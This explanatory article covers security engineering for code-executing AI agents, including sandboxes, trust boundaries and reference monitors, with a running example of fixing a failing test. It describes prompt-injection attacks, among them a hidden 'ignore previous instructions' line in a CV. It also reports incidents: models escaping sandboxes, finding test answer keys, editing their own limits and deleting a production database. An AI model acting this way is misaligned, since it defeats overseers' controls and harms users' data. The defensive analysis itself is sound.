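# Safety engineering when AI models execute code rather than emit text

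## What happens when a model's output is run as code

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. In a chatbot, a person reads the output and decides whether to act on it. Many developers now connect models to software that acts on the output without a person reading it first. If such a model produces a command to delete a folder, the software runs it and deletes the folder.

This kind of system is usually called an agent, which is a model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software makes available, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. That software, called the harness, turns the model's output into tool calls and returns the results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition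 and adds that the agent acts for a user who states the task in ordinary language. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government security agencies from five countries, makes the same distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use, and agentic AI, which connects to other software and can plan and act without human intervention.

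A person who has to apply a model's output by hand can prevent some harm, even if nobody designed that step for safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes chat assistants in its glossary as giving text "you must apply yourself". That person may notice that a bad command looks wrong, or may lack the access to run it. Without that person, the outcome depends on what the model wrote and what the computer allows.

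### The example: a failing test

The example from here on is an ordinary programming task. A developer keeps a project in a repository, a folder whose history of changes the program Git records. The project has automated tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended, and one of them fails. The developer starts a coding agent in the folder and asks it to fix the failing test, install what it needs and open a pull request. Installing means downloading a package, which is code that someone else has published for reuse. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into the project's main copy, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub, where colleagues can review it.

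In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, "fix the failing tests" breaks down into six steps. With the installation and the pull request added, the job runs roughly as follows:

1. The harness starts in the project folder and loads the request, along with any standing instructions that the project keeps for agents.
2. The agent runs the tests and reads the error output.
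3. It searches for the relevant source files and reads them.
4. It edits one or more files.
5. It installs a package that the tests need and the machine lacks.
6. It runs the tests again.
7. It records the change in Git and uploads it to the hosting site under the developer's account.
8. It opens the pull request, which a colleague reviews and merges.

The task is typical. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), a review of how developers build agents, opens with a close variant, which is to add a feature to a large repository, run the tests and open a pull request.

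### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, works. Its harness first assembles a prompt, which is a list of items that includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may write to, the current folder and finally the user's message. The harness sends this list to the model, which runs on a remote server. The server converts the text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model generates more tokens, and the server converts those back into text.

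The response either contains a tool call or is a message for the user, which ends the work. When the agent in the example first runs the tests, the tool call is a short structured record with the name of the shell tool (a shell is the program that runs typed commands), the command, the folder to run it in and perhaps a time limit. Nothing happens on the developer's machine until the harness parses the record and passes the command to the operating system, which runs it. The harness then appends the command's output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so each new prompt begins with the old one. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Everything from the user's request to that message counts as one turn, and Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls.

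Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own," and *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's models. The model only proposes a call, and this is useful because the ordinary software that runs the call can also block it. But the distinction can give false comfort, because the basic loop in Anthropic's documentation simply runs the requested tool and continues until a response contains no tool request. Unless somebody adds a check, every proposed call runs a moment later.

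In a chat, the reply comes before any consequences, but an agent's closing message, such as "I added the file you asked for", reaches the user after the files have changed. That message is also model output rather than a record of what ran, so a user who wants to know what ran has to check the harness's log.

### What the operating system allows

A running program is called a process. It depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file, connecting to a network or starting another program. The kernel compares the process's identity with the permissions on whatever the process is trying to use, then grants or refuses the request. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows keeps this identity in a process token and uses access control lists to specify who may read, write or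 execute each file. Other operating systems work on the same idea but differ in detail.

A program normally runs with the identity of the user who started it, and so do any programs it starts. This is because a program such as a text editor has to be able to open any document its user is allowed to open, and the operating system can't determine in advance which one that will be. The arrangement assumes that a program does what its user wants. But the kernel checks only whose process it is, not why the process is opening a file, so it treats a deletion command generated by a model the same as one the developer typed. Wiesen notes that without a sandbox, Codex can do everything its user can do.

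Restrictions pass down in the same way, so if the harness starts a command with reduced permissions, every process the command starts has those reduced permissions too. Sandboxes rely on this inheritance. A sandbox is an execution environment whose limits on files, network and processes are set from outside the code that runs in it.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps to show what is new about running code the user did not write. An app does a fixed set of things. Its developer selects the permissions in advance, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent writes new commands for each task, so there is no fixed program to read, and the permissions it needs become clear only once the user has stated the task.

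The user's rights also extend beyond the machine. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves someone's identity to a service. Developers' computers tend to hold several, often in plain files where command-line programs can find them. A process that can read such a file can act as the developer on the remote service, and the local kernel cannot control what happens there. Damage there may also be harder to repair. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

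Containers and virtual machines are two common ways to limit code's access to the user's computer. A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of files and network, usually sharing a kernel with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes how the company uses both in different products, depending partly on who the users are.

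### Four settings in which output takes effect

The least risky place to run a model's code is a container on the model provider's own servers. The container in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and no internet connection, and code in it can reach only the files in its workspace. A bad command there can ruin little beyond the uploaded files and the answer. These limits also make the container less useful, because an agent confined to it could not download a package or open a pull request. Providers' containers differ in what code can reach, and OpenAI's permit some network access. As Xu and colleagues describe them, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediary program that enforces a list of approved destinations, and the container holds placeholders instead of real credentials.

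Coding agents more often run shell commands on the user's own machine. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The products limit this access by default. Codex, for example, can read files almost anywhere but write only inside the working folder, and it can reach the internet only if the user turns that on. These limits may not cover everything the harness starts, though. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies to its own shell tool but not to tools from MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect an agent to other services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic likewise lists local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) among the processes that run with the user's full access.

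Model output can also run as code without an agent. If a website inserts a model's summary of a customer review into a page unchanged, and the summary contains JavaScript, each visitor's browser will execute it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software weaknesses, covers this case along with database queries that a model writes and text that an application passes straight to a shell. The program that receives a string determines whether it is treated as text or code, though the developer may well believe that the application only handles text. The code runs with the receiving program's permissions, such as those of the visitor's logged-in session in a browser or the application's account in a database. A downstream consumer is any program, service or person that reads model output and acts on it, at once or later.

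In the remaining setting, "Later," people put generated code into production, the live system that customers use. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves behind. That code may run for years, on servers the agent never touched and with access to data the agent never had. By then, any sandbox around the agent has no effect. A person again reads the output, as with a chat reply, but has to find a flaw in code that may pass all its tests.

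### Prompt injection

Tool results go back into the prompt, so whoever wrote the files, web pages and error messages that an agent reads can influence what it does next. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. People call this kind indirect because the candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system.

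In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that someone enters on a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. Language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a stranger's file. Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles of different priority, and models can learn to give some labels more weight, but this does not guarantee separation as a parameterised query does. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully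 prevent prompt injection.

A harness can't strip out every instruction that comes from a file or a tool. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent often needs these instructions: a tool's documentation contains instructions for calling it, and one bug report may refer to another that the agent ought to read. They distinguish a helpful instruction from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where the text came from.

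A successful prompt injection makes a chatbot give a misleading answer. For agents, David C advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Where harm comes from

Anthropic groups the security risks of agents by whether the user, the model or an outsider starts the harmful action.

User misuse includes both deliberate harm and carelessness. For example, a user might ask the agent to get around a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

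Model misbehaviour means that the agent takes a harmful action nobody requested. Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were running on so that they could decrypt its answer key. The company does not say how often such incidents occur. Its engineers doubt that better models alone will reduce the problem. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

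External attackers work through the tools, files and network connections the agent uses. Their methods include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

These categories sometimes overlap. An attacker can persuade an honest user to paste in a harmful prompt, so the model receives it as the user's own instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case that is also hard to classify. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. This could be called misuse by a user, an attack, or poor judgement by the model, but in each case the agent could delete the logs because it had permission. The agencies write that "privileges assigned to agents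 directly determine the level of risk."

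## How deployment priorities change

A company that deploys a chatbot mainly has to think about what people will read. If the model's output runs as code, the company also has to work out what the model can access, who would notice a mistake and whether anyone could repair the damage. The table compares these two kinds of deployment.

| | Text only | Code execution |
|---|---|---|
| What a failure is | A false, harmful or confidential statement | Any of these, or an unwanted action such as deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger |
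| Who notices | Often the reader, if they know the subject well enough | Possibly nobody until something stops working, unless someone is watching logs or alerts |
| How fast it takes effect | When someone believes the text or acts on it | Usually within seconds of the tool call |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Often, if the reader has not yet acted | Depends on the system: Git can restore a file, but nobody can recall data that has left the network |
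| Which controls matter | Training, filters and the reader's judgement | The same controls, plus limits on permissions and network access, sandboxes, logs and backups |
| Which resources run short | Graphics processors (GPUs), which run the model | GPUs, plus the ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and disks of the machines that run the tools |

Text still poses risks when a model can execute code. In the running example, a colleague reads the agent's description of its pull request before merging, and a false description could persuade them to accept a bad change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, including the tendency to make plausible false statements. When several agents work together, one may treat another's false statement as fact and act on it. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical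 advice can also do far more harm than a coding agent that breaks a test.

### A deletion in nine seconds

An incident from April 2026 shows how little time there may be to notice a mistake. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, who said the agent deleted the production database and all backups of its storage volume with a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours.

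Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, so the outcome depended on how Railway handled deletions. Railway waited before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, which gave the customer time to cancel, but it erased the data at once when a program sent the same request through the API (the interface for other software). Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data. The company then extended the delay to the API, and it told a customer in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that the grace period is two days.

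This repair did not change the model. An agent could send the same mistaken request again, but the customer would now have two days to cancel it.

### Likelihood times damage

Engineers often estimate a task's risk as its expected loss, *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance that the task ends in a harmful failure and *D* is the average damage from such a failure.

Anthropic describes its own deployments in terms of these two components. Its engineers say training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as models become more capable and get more access. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, a level of access the company says it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

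Lower likelihood can easily fail to make up for wider access. The figures below are invented for illustration:

- An early assistant causes a harmful failure once in 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs $1,000. The expected loss is 1/1,000 × $1,000 = $1 per task.
- A better assistant fails once in 10,000 tasks, which is 10 times rarer. Because it works so well, the company connects it to more systems, and a failure now costs 100 times as much, or $100,000. The expected loss is 1/10,000 × $100,000 = $10 per task.

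The assistant is ten times more reliable, but the expected loss is ten times higher. To bring the expected loss back to $1, the company could make failures another ten times rarer, or it could restrict the assistant's access until a failure costs only $10,000.

The effect of restricting access is easier to check. An engineer can list the files and accounts that a process can reach. If the list is right, it gives an upper limit on the damage from a single failure, known as the blast radius, however wrong the estimate of *p* is. And *p* is hard to estimate. The six agencies say that current tests of agents only partially capture real conditions and that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An attacker also chooses inputs that make failure likely, so a failure rate measured on ordinary work is a poor predictor of the failure rate under attack.

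Total risk also depends on how much work the agent does. A company that gives its agent ten times as many tasks can expect ten times the total loss, even if the risk of each task stays the same. Within a task, the risk grows with the number of tool calls, and Bolin says a single turn may include hundreds. If each call had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of 200 calls did so would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since an injected instruction that affects one call will probably affect the next, but the calculation shows why a low rate per call can still be a problem.

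An average also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or concentrated. A small company might easily absorb a $10 loss on every task but not survive a single $100,000 loss in 10,000 tasks, though the expected loss per task is the same.

The calculation so far leaves out the benefits. Suppose the early assistant saved $5 of a developer's time per task and the better one saves $50. After expected losses, the company gains $4 per task from the early assistant and $40 from the better one, so it should prefer the better one despite its larger expected loss. Anthropic similarly argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, the cost of not deploying them grows until the calculation "tips heavily toward adoption", as long as the products can be made safe.

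Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But in April 2026 it reached the opposite conclusion about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose blast radius it judged too high for release. It expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate once defenders had strengthened critical systems.

A company may also leave other people's losses out of its calculation. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental businesses that relied on its software lost service too, although they had not chosen to use an agent.

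### The agencies' advice

The six cyber agencies are more cautious than Anthropic. Their guidance is that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan deployments accordingly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over ...".

Earlier in the document, the agencies recommend practical measures for resilience, reversibility and containment. For resilience, they want an agent to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and the wider system to keep partly working when a component fails. For reversibility, they ask organisations to classify an agent's possible actions partly by whether they are reversible, and to keep a way to return to a known good version. For containment, they recommend separating agents from each other and from important systems so that a failure in one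 place does not spread.

The agencies recommend that early deployments begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. An organisation should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It can increase access and autonomy in phases, but should keep evaluating the agent to decide whether to extend them further or take access away. Governance, monitoring and human oversight have to be in place first, since the agencies call them "essential prerequisites" rather than optional safeguards.

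They also suggest asking whether the job needs an agent at all. If a repetitive task has little value, dropping it may be less risky than automating it.

How far the phases may go isn't entirely clear. The introduction says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while the conclusion says to begin with low-risk ones, which implies that others may follow. Either way, routine access to important internal services goes well beyond where the agencies would have most organisations start. Anthropic and the agencies may differ partly because Anthropic is describing systems that its own specialists build and watch, whereas the agencies are writing for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry in general.

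In a cautious first stage, the coding agent might work in a copy of the repository, without access to customer data or production credentials. The agent would fix the test and produce a change for the developer to upload. If that went well, the organisation could let the agent open the pull request itself. Permission to merge or deploy the change would be a separate decision, because a mistake at that point could do much more damage.

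### Starting and keeping environments

Running code for many users also requires different engineering from serving text. A text service keeps little more than the conversation between messages, while a code-executing service has to start an isolated environment for each task and keep it in the right state until the task ends. If the coding agent installs a package in step 5, the package must still be there when the tests run in step 6. Mistakes also persist, so a file that the agent damages early on stays damaged until something restores it.

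*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate its agents. One unit of about 160 machines runs roughly 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 open at once. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes, and 1% last more than three hours.

About 90% of these sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the CPU capacity reserved for them, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to generate its next action. DeepSeek can therefore fit thousands of containers on one machine. Memory is harder to share, since files and running services may occupy it long after the CPU goes idle. These figures come from training and evaluation, where sandboxes start in large batches, so usage may differ in a service with ordinary customers.

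Operators can't always fully prepare an environment in advance. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them, the agent's code needed new packages after the first turn. In the paper's test, starting from an image not already stored on the machine took 17.4 seconds.

### How much time and memory tools take

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of a coding agent. The researchers ran Claude Code 144 times on software engineering tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark, giving each task its own container with no resource limits. All runs took place on one 24-core machine with 128 GB of memory. The model was GLM-4.7-Flash, running locally, for 111 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5, running in the cloud, for the other 33. The researchers sampled CPU and memory use once a second.

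Starting the environment and running tools together took 55–60% of the total time, and the model's own work took the rest. Start-up accounted for 31–48%, mostly because the container software had to adjust file ownership in images of several gigabytes. Another set-up might avoid much of this. Tool calls accounted for 13–24% of the total time, but their share rises to about 20% with Haiku and 35% with GLM if start-up is excluded.

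Two later studies give similar shares for coding. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses) on the same 11 tasks and found that tool execution took roughly 22–43% of the time. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found an average of 39% across three coding benchmarks. The share was 62% when agents looked up answers in a large local collection of documents and 10.5% when they searched the web, where they mostly waited for remote services. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports shares of up to nearly 90% for some retrieval and chemistry tasks.

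Memory use comes in short bursts. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, the harness used about 185 MB throughout, and a tool call could raise the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. The increase depended heavily on the command. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, while the largest 5% of spikes from running tests exceeded 518 MB with Haiku. So in the running example, checking the fix could easily need more memory than everything else the agent does.

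The studies disagree about which resource runs out first. Zheng and colleagues found that it was memory. If an operator reserved enough memory for each agent's peak, 128 GB would hold only 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of the machine's CPU capacity. But they calculated this from agents running one at a time. Choi and colleagues replayed recorded model outputs at up to six requests a second, so that tool calls from different tasks overlapped. One coding benchmark was limited by CPU time and another by the disk, while memory use stayed small. Part of the difference is probably that Choi and colleagues measured only the containers that ran the tools, whereas each of Zheng's containers also held the harness.

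The choice of harness also affects peak memory. Hong attributes 53% of the variation in peak memory to the harness and only 4% to the task. But in the runs by Zheng and colleagues, which all used the same harness, peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks. Hong's 11 tasks may have been more alike. An operator would do better to measure its own agents on its own tasks than to rely on figures from these studies.

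Speeding up a model would tend to increase the load on the machines that run its tools, because more tool calls would overlap. When Choi and colleagues made the model's responses three times slower, fewer calls overlapped, and two-core tool containers hit their CPU limit in 41% of scheduling periods, down from 78%. Demand for CPUs has also grown across the industry. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* that Intel could not meet demand in the third quarter of 2026, and that agents were a big reason for that demand.

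GPUs remain a constraint. According to *KAIROS* (2026), a study of how to serve agents with less power, the GPUs that run the model still draw most of the electricity. Their memory also fills up as an agent's conversation gets longer.

### What limits cost

Resource limits are a safety control as well as a way to share machines. The six agencies recommend using them to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. An agent can also waste resources when no attacker is involved. Zheng and colleagues saw one run the same test command up to 56 times in a row.

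A limit that stops a runaway agent can also ruin useful work. If the operator sets a container's memory limit near its average use, the operating system may kill the agent during an ordinary test run, and the agent loses the context it has built up. A limit set at peak use avoids this but leaves more than 90% of the reserved memory unused.

Limits on access involve a similar trade-off, since an agent in a container with no internet connection can't install a package or open a pull request. But tight boundaries can also make an agent more convenient. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can work unattended instead of asking for approval at each step.

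The effect of a limit also depends on the task. Choi and colleagues limited simultaneous tool calls to the number of processor cores. Document retrieval became about three times faster because the calls no longer competed for the processor, but coding tasks became nearly three times slower because they spent so long in the queue.

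## Drawing the trust boundary

Every limit on an agent needs some component to enforce it. Suppose the coding agent may upload only its own change. A designer could put that rule in the model's instructions, have the harness check each command, or block every other destination on the network. Each choice relies on a different component working correctly. The designer therefore has to draw a trust boundary, a line where a more trusted component checks data or requests from a less trusted one before acting on them.

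*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the model belongs on the untrusted side of the trust boundary. It is a position paper by the group that wrote the earlier report by Christodorescu and colleagues. The group posted it in May 2026 and has since revised it.

### Why treat the model as untrusted

The argument starts from prompt injection by an attacker who controls only some of the text that the agent reads, such as a package's documentation. The attacker has no access to the model's internals and has not broken into any of the surrounding software.

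A model can't reliably separate instructions from data, so it may obey instructions that appear in the data it reads. Developers have tried to train models to make this distinction, but the researchers doubt that training will ever be enough. They point to image classifiers, where attackers repeatedly got past defences built into the model, and say that persistent attackers have done the same to language models without much extra effort. Their prediction that this will continue is conjecture, but the argument also works with the weaker premise that nobody can currently show that a given model will resist every input an attacker might try.

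If so, an attacker could be behind any tool call. The researchers conclude that something outside the model must check each call against a security policy before the call takes effect. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets that policy, and nothing the agent reads can add permissions.

An operating system kernel already has to stay safe whatever a hostile program asks it to do. The researchers want the software that confines an agent to meet the same standard, since the model might attack that software too.

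The check works the same way whatever caused the bad request. The monitor would refuse an agent's call to delete a folder whether the agent was following an injected instruction or had misread the task. The researchers don't count a blocked action as a security violation, so a system can be secure in their sense even if an attacker repeatedly fools the model. Their definition covers what the agent does through its tools and leaves out false statements, such as a misleading pull request description.

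### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure could break the security policy, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. The trusted computing base is the set of all such components. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in this base the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, which permits or refuses each requested action according to the policy. Tools and their results are normally outside it.

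A product that relies on its model to refuse bad requests has the model in its trusted computing base, even if nobody planned it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a legitimate user might write a program to read files above their clearance. Anderson's panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, invoked on every attempt, and small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

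Anderson showed that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system's code ran on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

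Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles (page reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." This applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Under least privilege, every program and user works with the fewest privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error.

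They also recommend fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless a rule permits it. A forgotten rule then blocks a legitimate action, and a user soon complains. If access were allowed by default, a forgotten rule would let a harmful action succeed, and it may go unnoticed.

### What failed in eleven attacks

The researchers applied these older principles to eleven published attacks on agents. The counts below come from their table, which marks the principles each attack violated.

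| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data moves only where the policy allows | 11 | ChatGPT's Mac app sent a user's conversations to an outside server |
| Least privilege | 6 | A tool for testing web servers in the coding agent Devin could make any port public |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed model output to the terminal without checking it for control codes |
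| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit the settings that limited it |
| Human weak link: the design must allow for human mistakes | 2 | Tricks that work on people also got an agent to run a command from a web page |

Every attack violated secure information flow and at least one other principle. In Amp's case, the agent's list of pre-approved commands was in a file the agent could change. The researchers recommend making such files read-only for the agent and requiring a person to approve any change.

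The exact counts depend on judgement. In their written descriptions, the researchers also attribute the ChatGPT attack to a failure of least privilege, and an attack on Cursor to failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance, but the table omits these. Including them would raise the counts to seven, four and three.

Johann Rehberger, a member of the group, published ten of the eleven attacks, and many of them involved stealing data. The researchers also apply the information-flow principle broadly, counting cases where an agent accepted instructions from an unknown source, which would include almost any prompt injection. The table shows that old principles can describe new failures, but it is weak evidence about which failures are most common.

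### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the company had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

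According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

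A coding agent uses the developer's authority to act on text from people who don't have that authority. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore treats prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, but thinks language models are worse than the classical case. He calls them "inherently confusable" because programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can't fully fix a model.

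In Hardy's story, Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. But a model generates every tool call from its whole context, so nobody can tell which parts of a request came from the developer and which came from a stranger's documentation.

David C advises designers to constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards, which do not depend on a language model. If the remaining security risk is unacceptable, he says, the system may not be a good use for a language model. He also favours a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges.

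The rule is attractive but hard to follow in coding. Taken literally, it would stop the agent in the example as soon as it read a stranger's package documentation, because the stranger has no right to edit the developer's files. A partial solution is to have a separate agent do the reading. Anthropic notes that such a sub-agent can isolate untrusted content and return structured facts instead of raw text. But if the main agent trusts these facts more because they came from another agent, an attacker has a new way to influence it.

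### Claude Code before the trust prompt

When a developer opens a folder in Claude Code, the harness asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the harness read the project's settings at startup. These settings can contain hooks (commands that run automatically), so an attacker's hook could run on the computer of a developer who only wanted to look at a pull request.

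Claude Code violated the principle of complete mediation because some actions took place before its check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two such vulnerabilities. One, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, affected versions before 1.0.111 and let project code run too early. The other, which scored 7.5, could expose data such as the user's API keys and was fixed in version 2.0.65.

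Anthropic fixed all three cases it describes by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before interpreting or running a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

This puts the check in the right place, but the check still relies on a person's answer. If that person accepts the prompt without examining the folder, the folder's settings take effect, just as they would have before the repair.

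### Where the agent loop runs in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not rely on user approval. The company originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop (the part of the harness that calls the model and handles its tool requests). The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and a settings folder.

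In this design, no process outside the virtual machine could lift the restrictions for a particular command. Claude Code has such a process, which decides for each command whether to use the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox.

In the original Cowork design, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so the application didn't respond if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine breaks.

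| | Claude Code | Cowork, original | Cowork, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | On the user's computer | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer |
| Generated code | In a sandbox, unless a command gets an exception | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine |
| Who can grant exceptions | A process outside the sandbox, for each command, sometimes after asking the user | No component of the running system; the user chooses which folder to share | The user chooses folders and connectors; administrators decide which local add-ons to allow |
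| Main cost | A bad approval can remove the sandbox | A failed start makes the product unusable | More software outside the virtual machine has to work correctly |

Anthropic says that moving the loop outside the virtual machine had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code inside it can use. That seems right for generated code, but the loop handles output from an untrusted model, and a flaw in it could now affect the user's computer directly. The revised design depends on how Anthropic's engineers wrote the outside process, whereas the original prevented exceptions by having no outside process that could grant them.

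Anthropic also moved local MCP servers (add-on programs) out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine tended to break them, and some needed to reach programs on the user's computer, such as databases. The virtual machine no longer limits what these servers do, so an administrator who enables one extends the agent's reach beyond that boundary.

### The objection that robust models are enough

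Model training and filters already stop many attacks, while external controls take time to build, can slow the agent down, and sometimes block legitimate work. If models keep improving, a company might reasonably ask whether it needs these controls as well.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-level defences help but rejects them as the only boundary. One reason is that a model has to work out what the user meant, and the same instruction can mean different things in different contexts. The other is that its behaviour is fragile. It may respond differently to the same prompt, and even if its settings make its output repeatable, an attacker can change the input until the model does something prohibited. A second model used as a guard may not solve this, since attackers can craft inputs that get past both.

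The argument from fragility is stronger. A person can read an external policy before the task starts, and a file from an untrusted source can't rewrite it partway through. But whoever writes the policy also has to interpret the user's wishes, and the researchers admit that nobody can yet verify that a policy captures them.

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not stop attacks that come through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and the company concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

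### The objection that capable models will escape

The opposite objection is that external controls will fail as models improve, because a capable agent will find flaws in whatever confines it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who let GPT-5.6-Cyber try to break out of a virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough that the tester considered an off-the-shelf virtual machine inadequate for an agent with strong hacking skills. Even seemingly harmless features, such as a display, gave it more software to attack.

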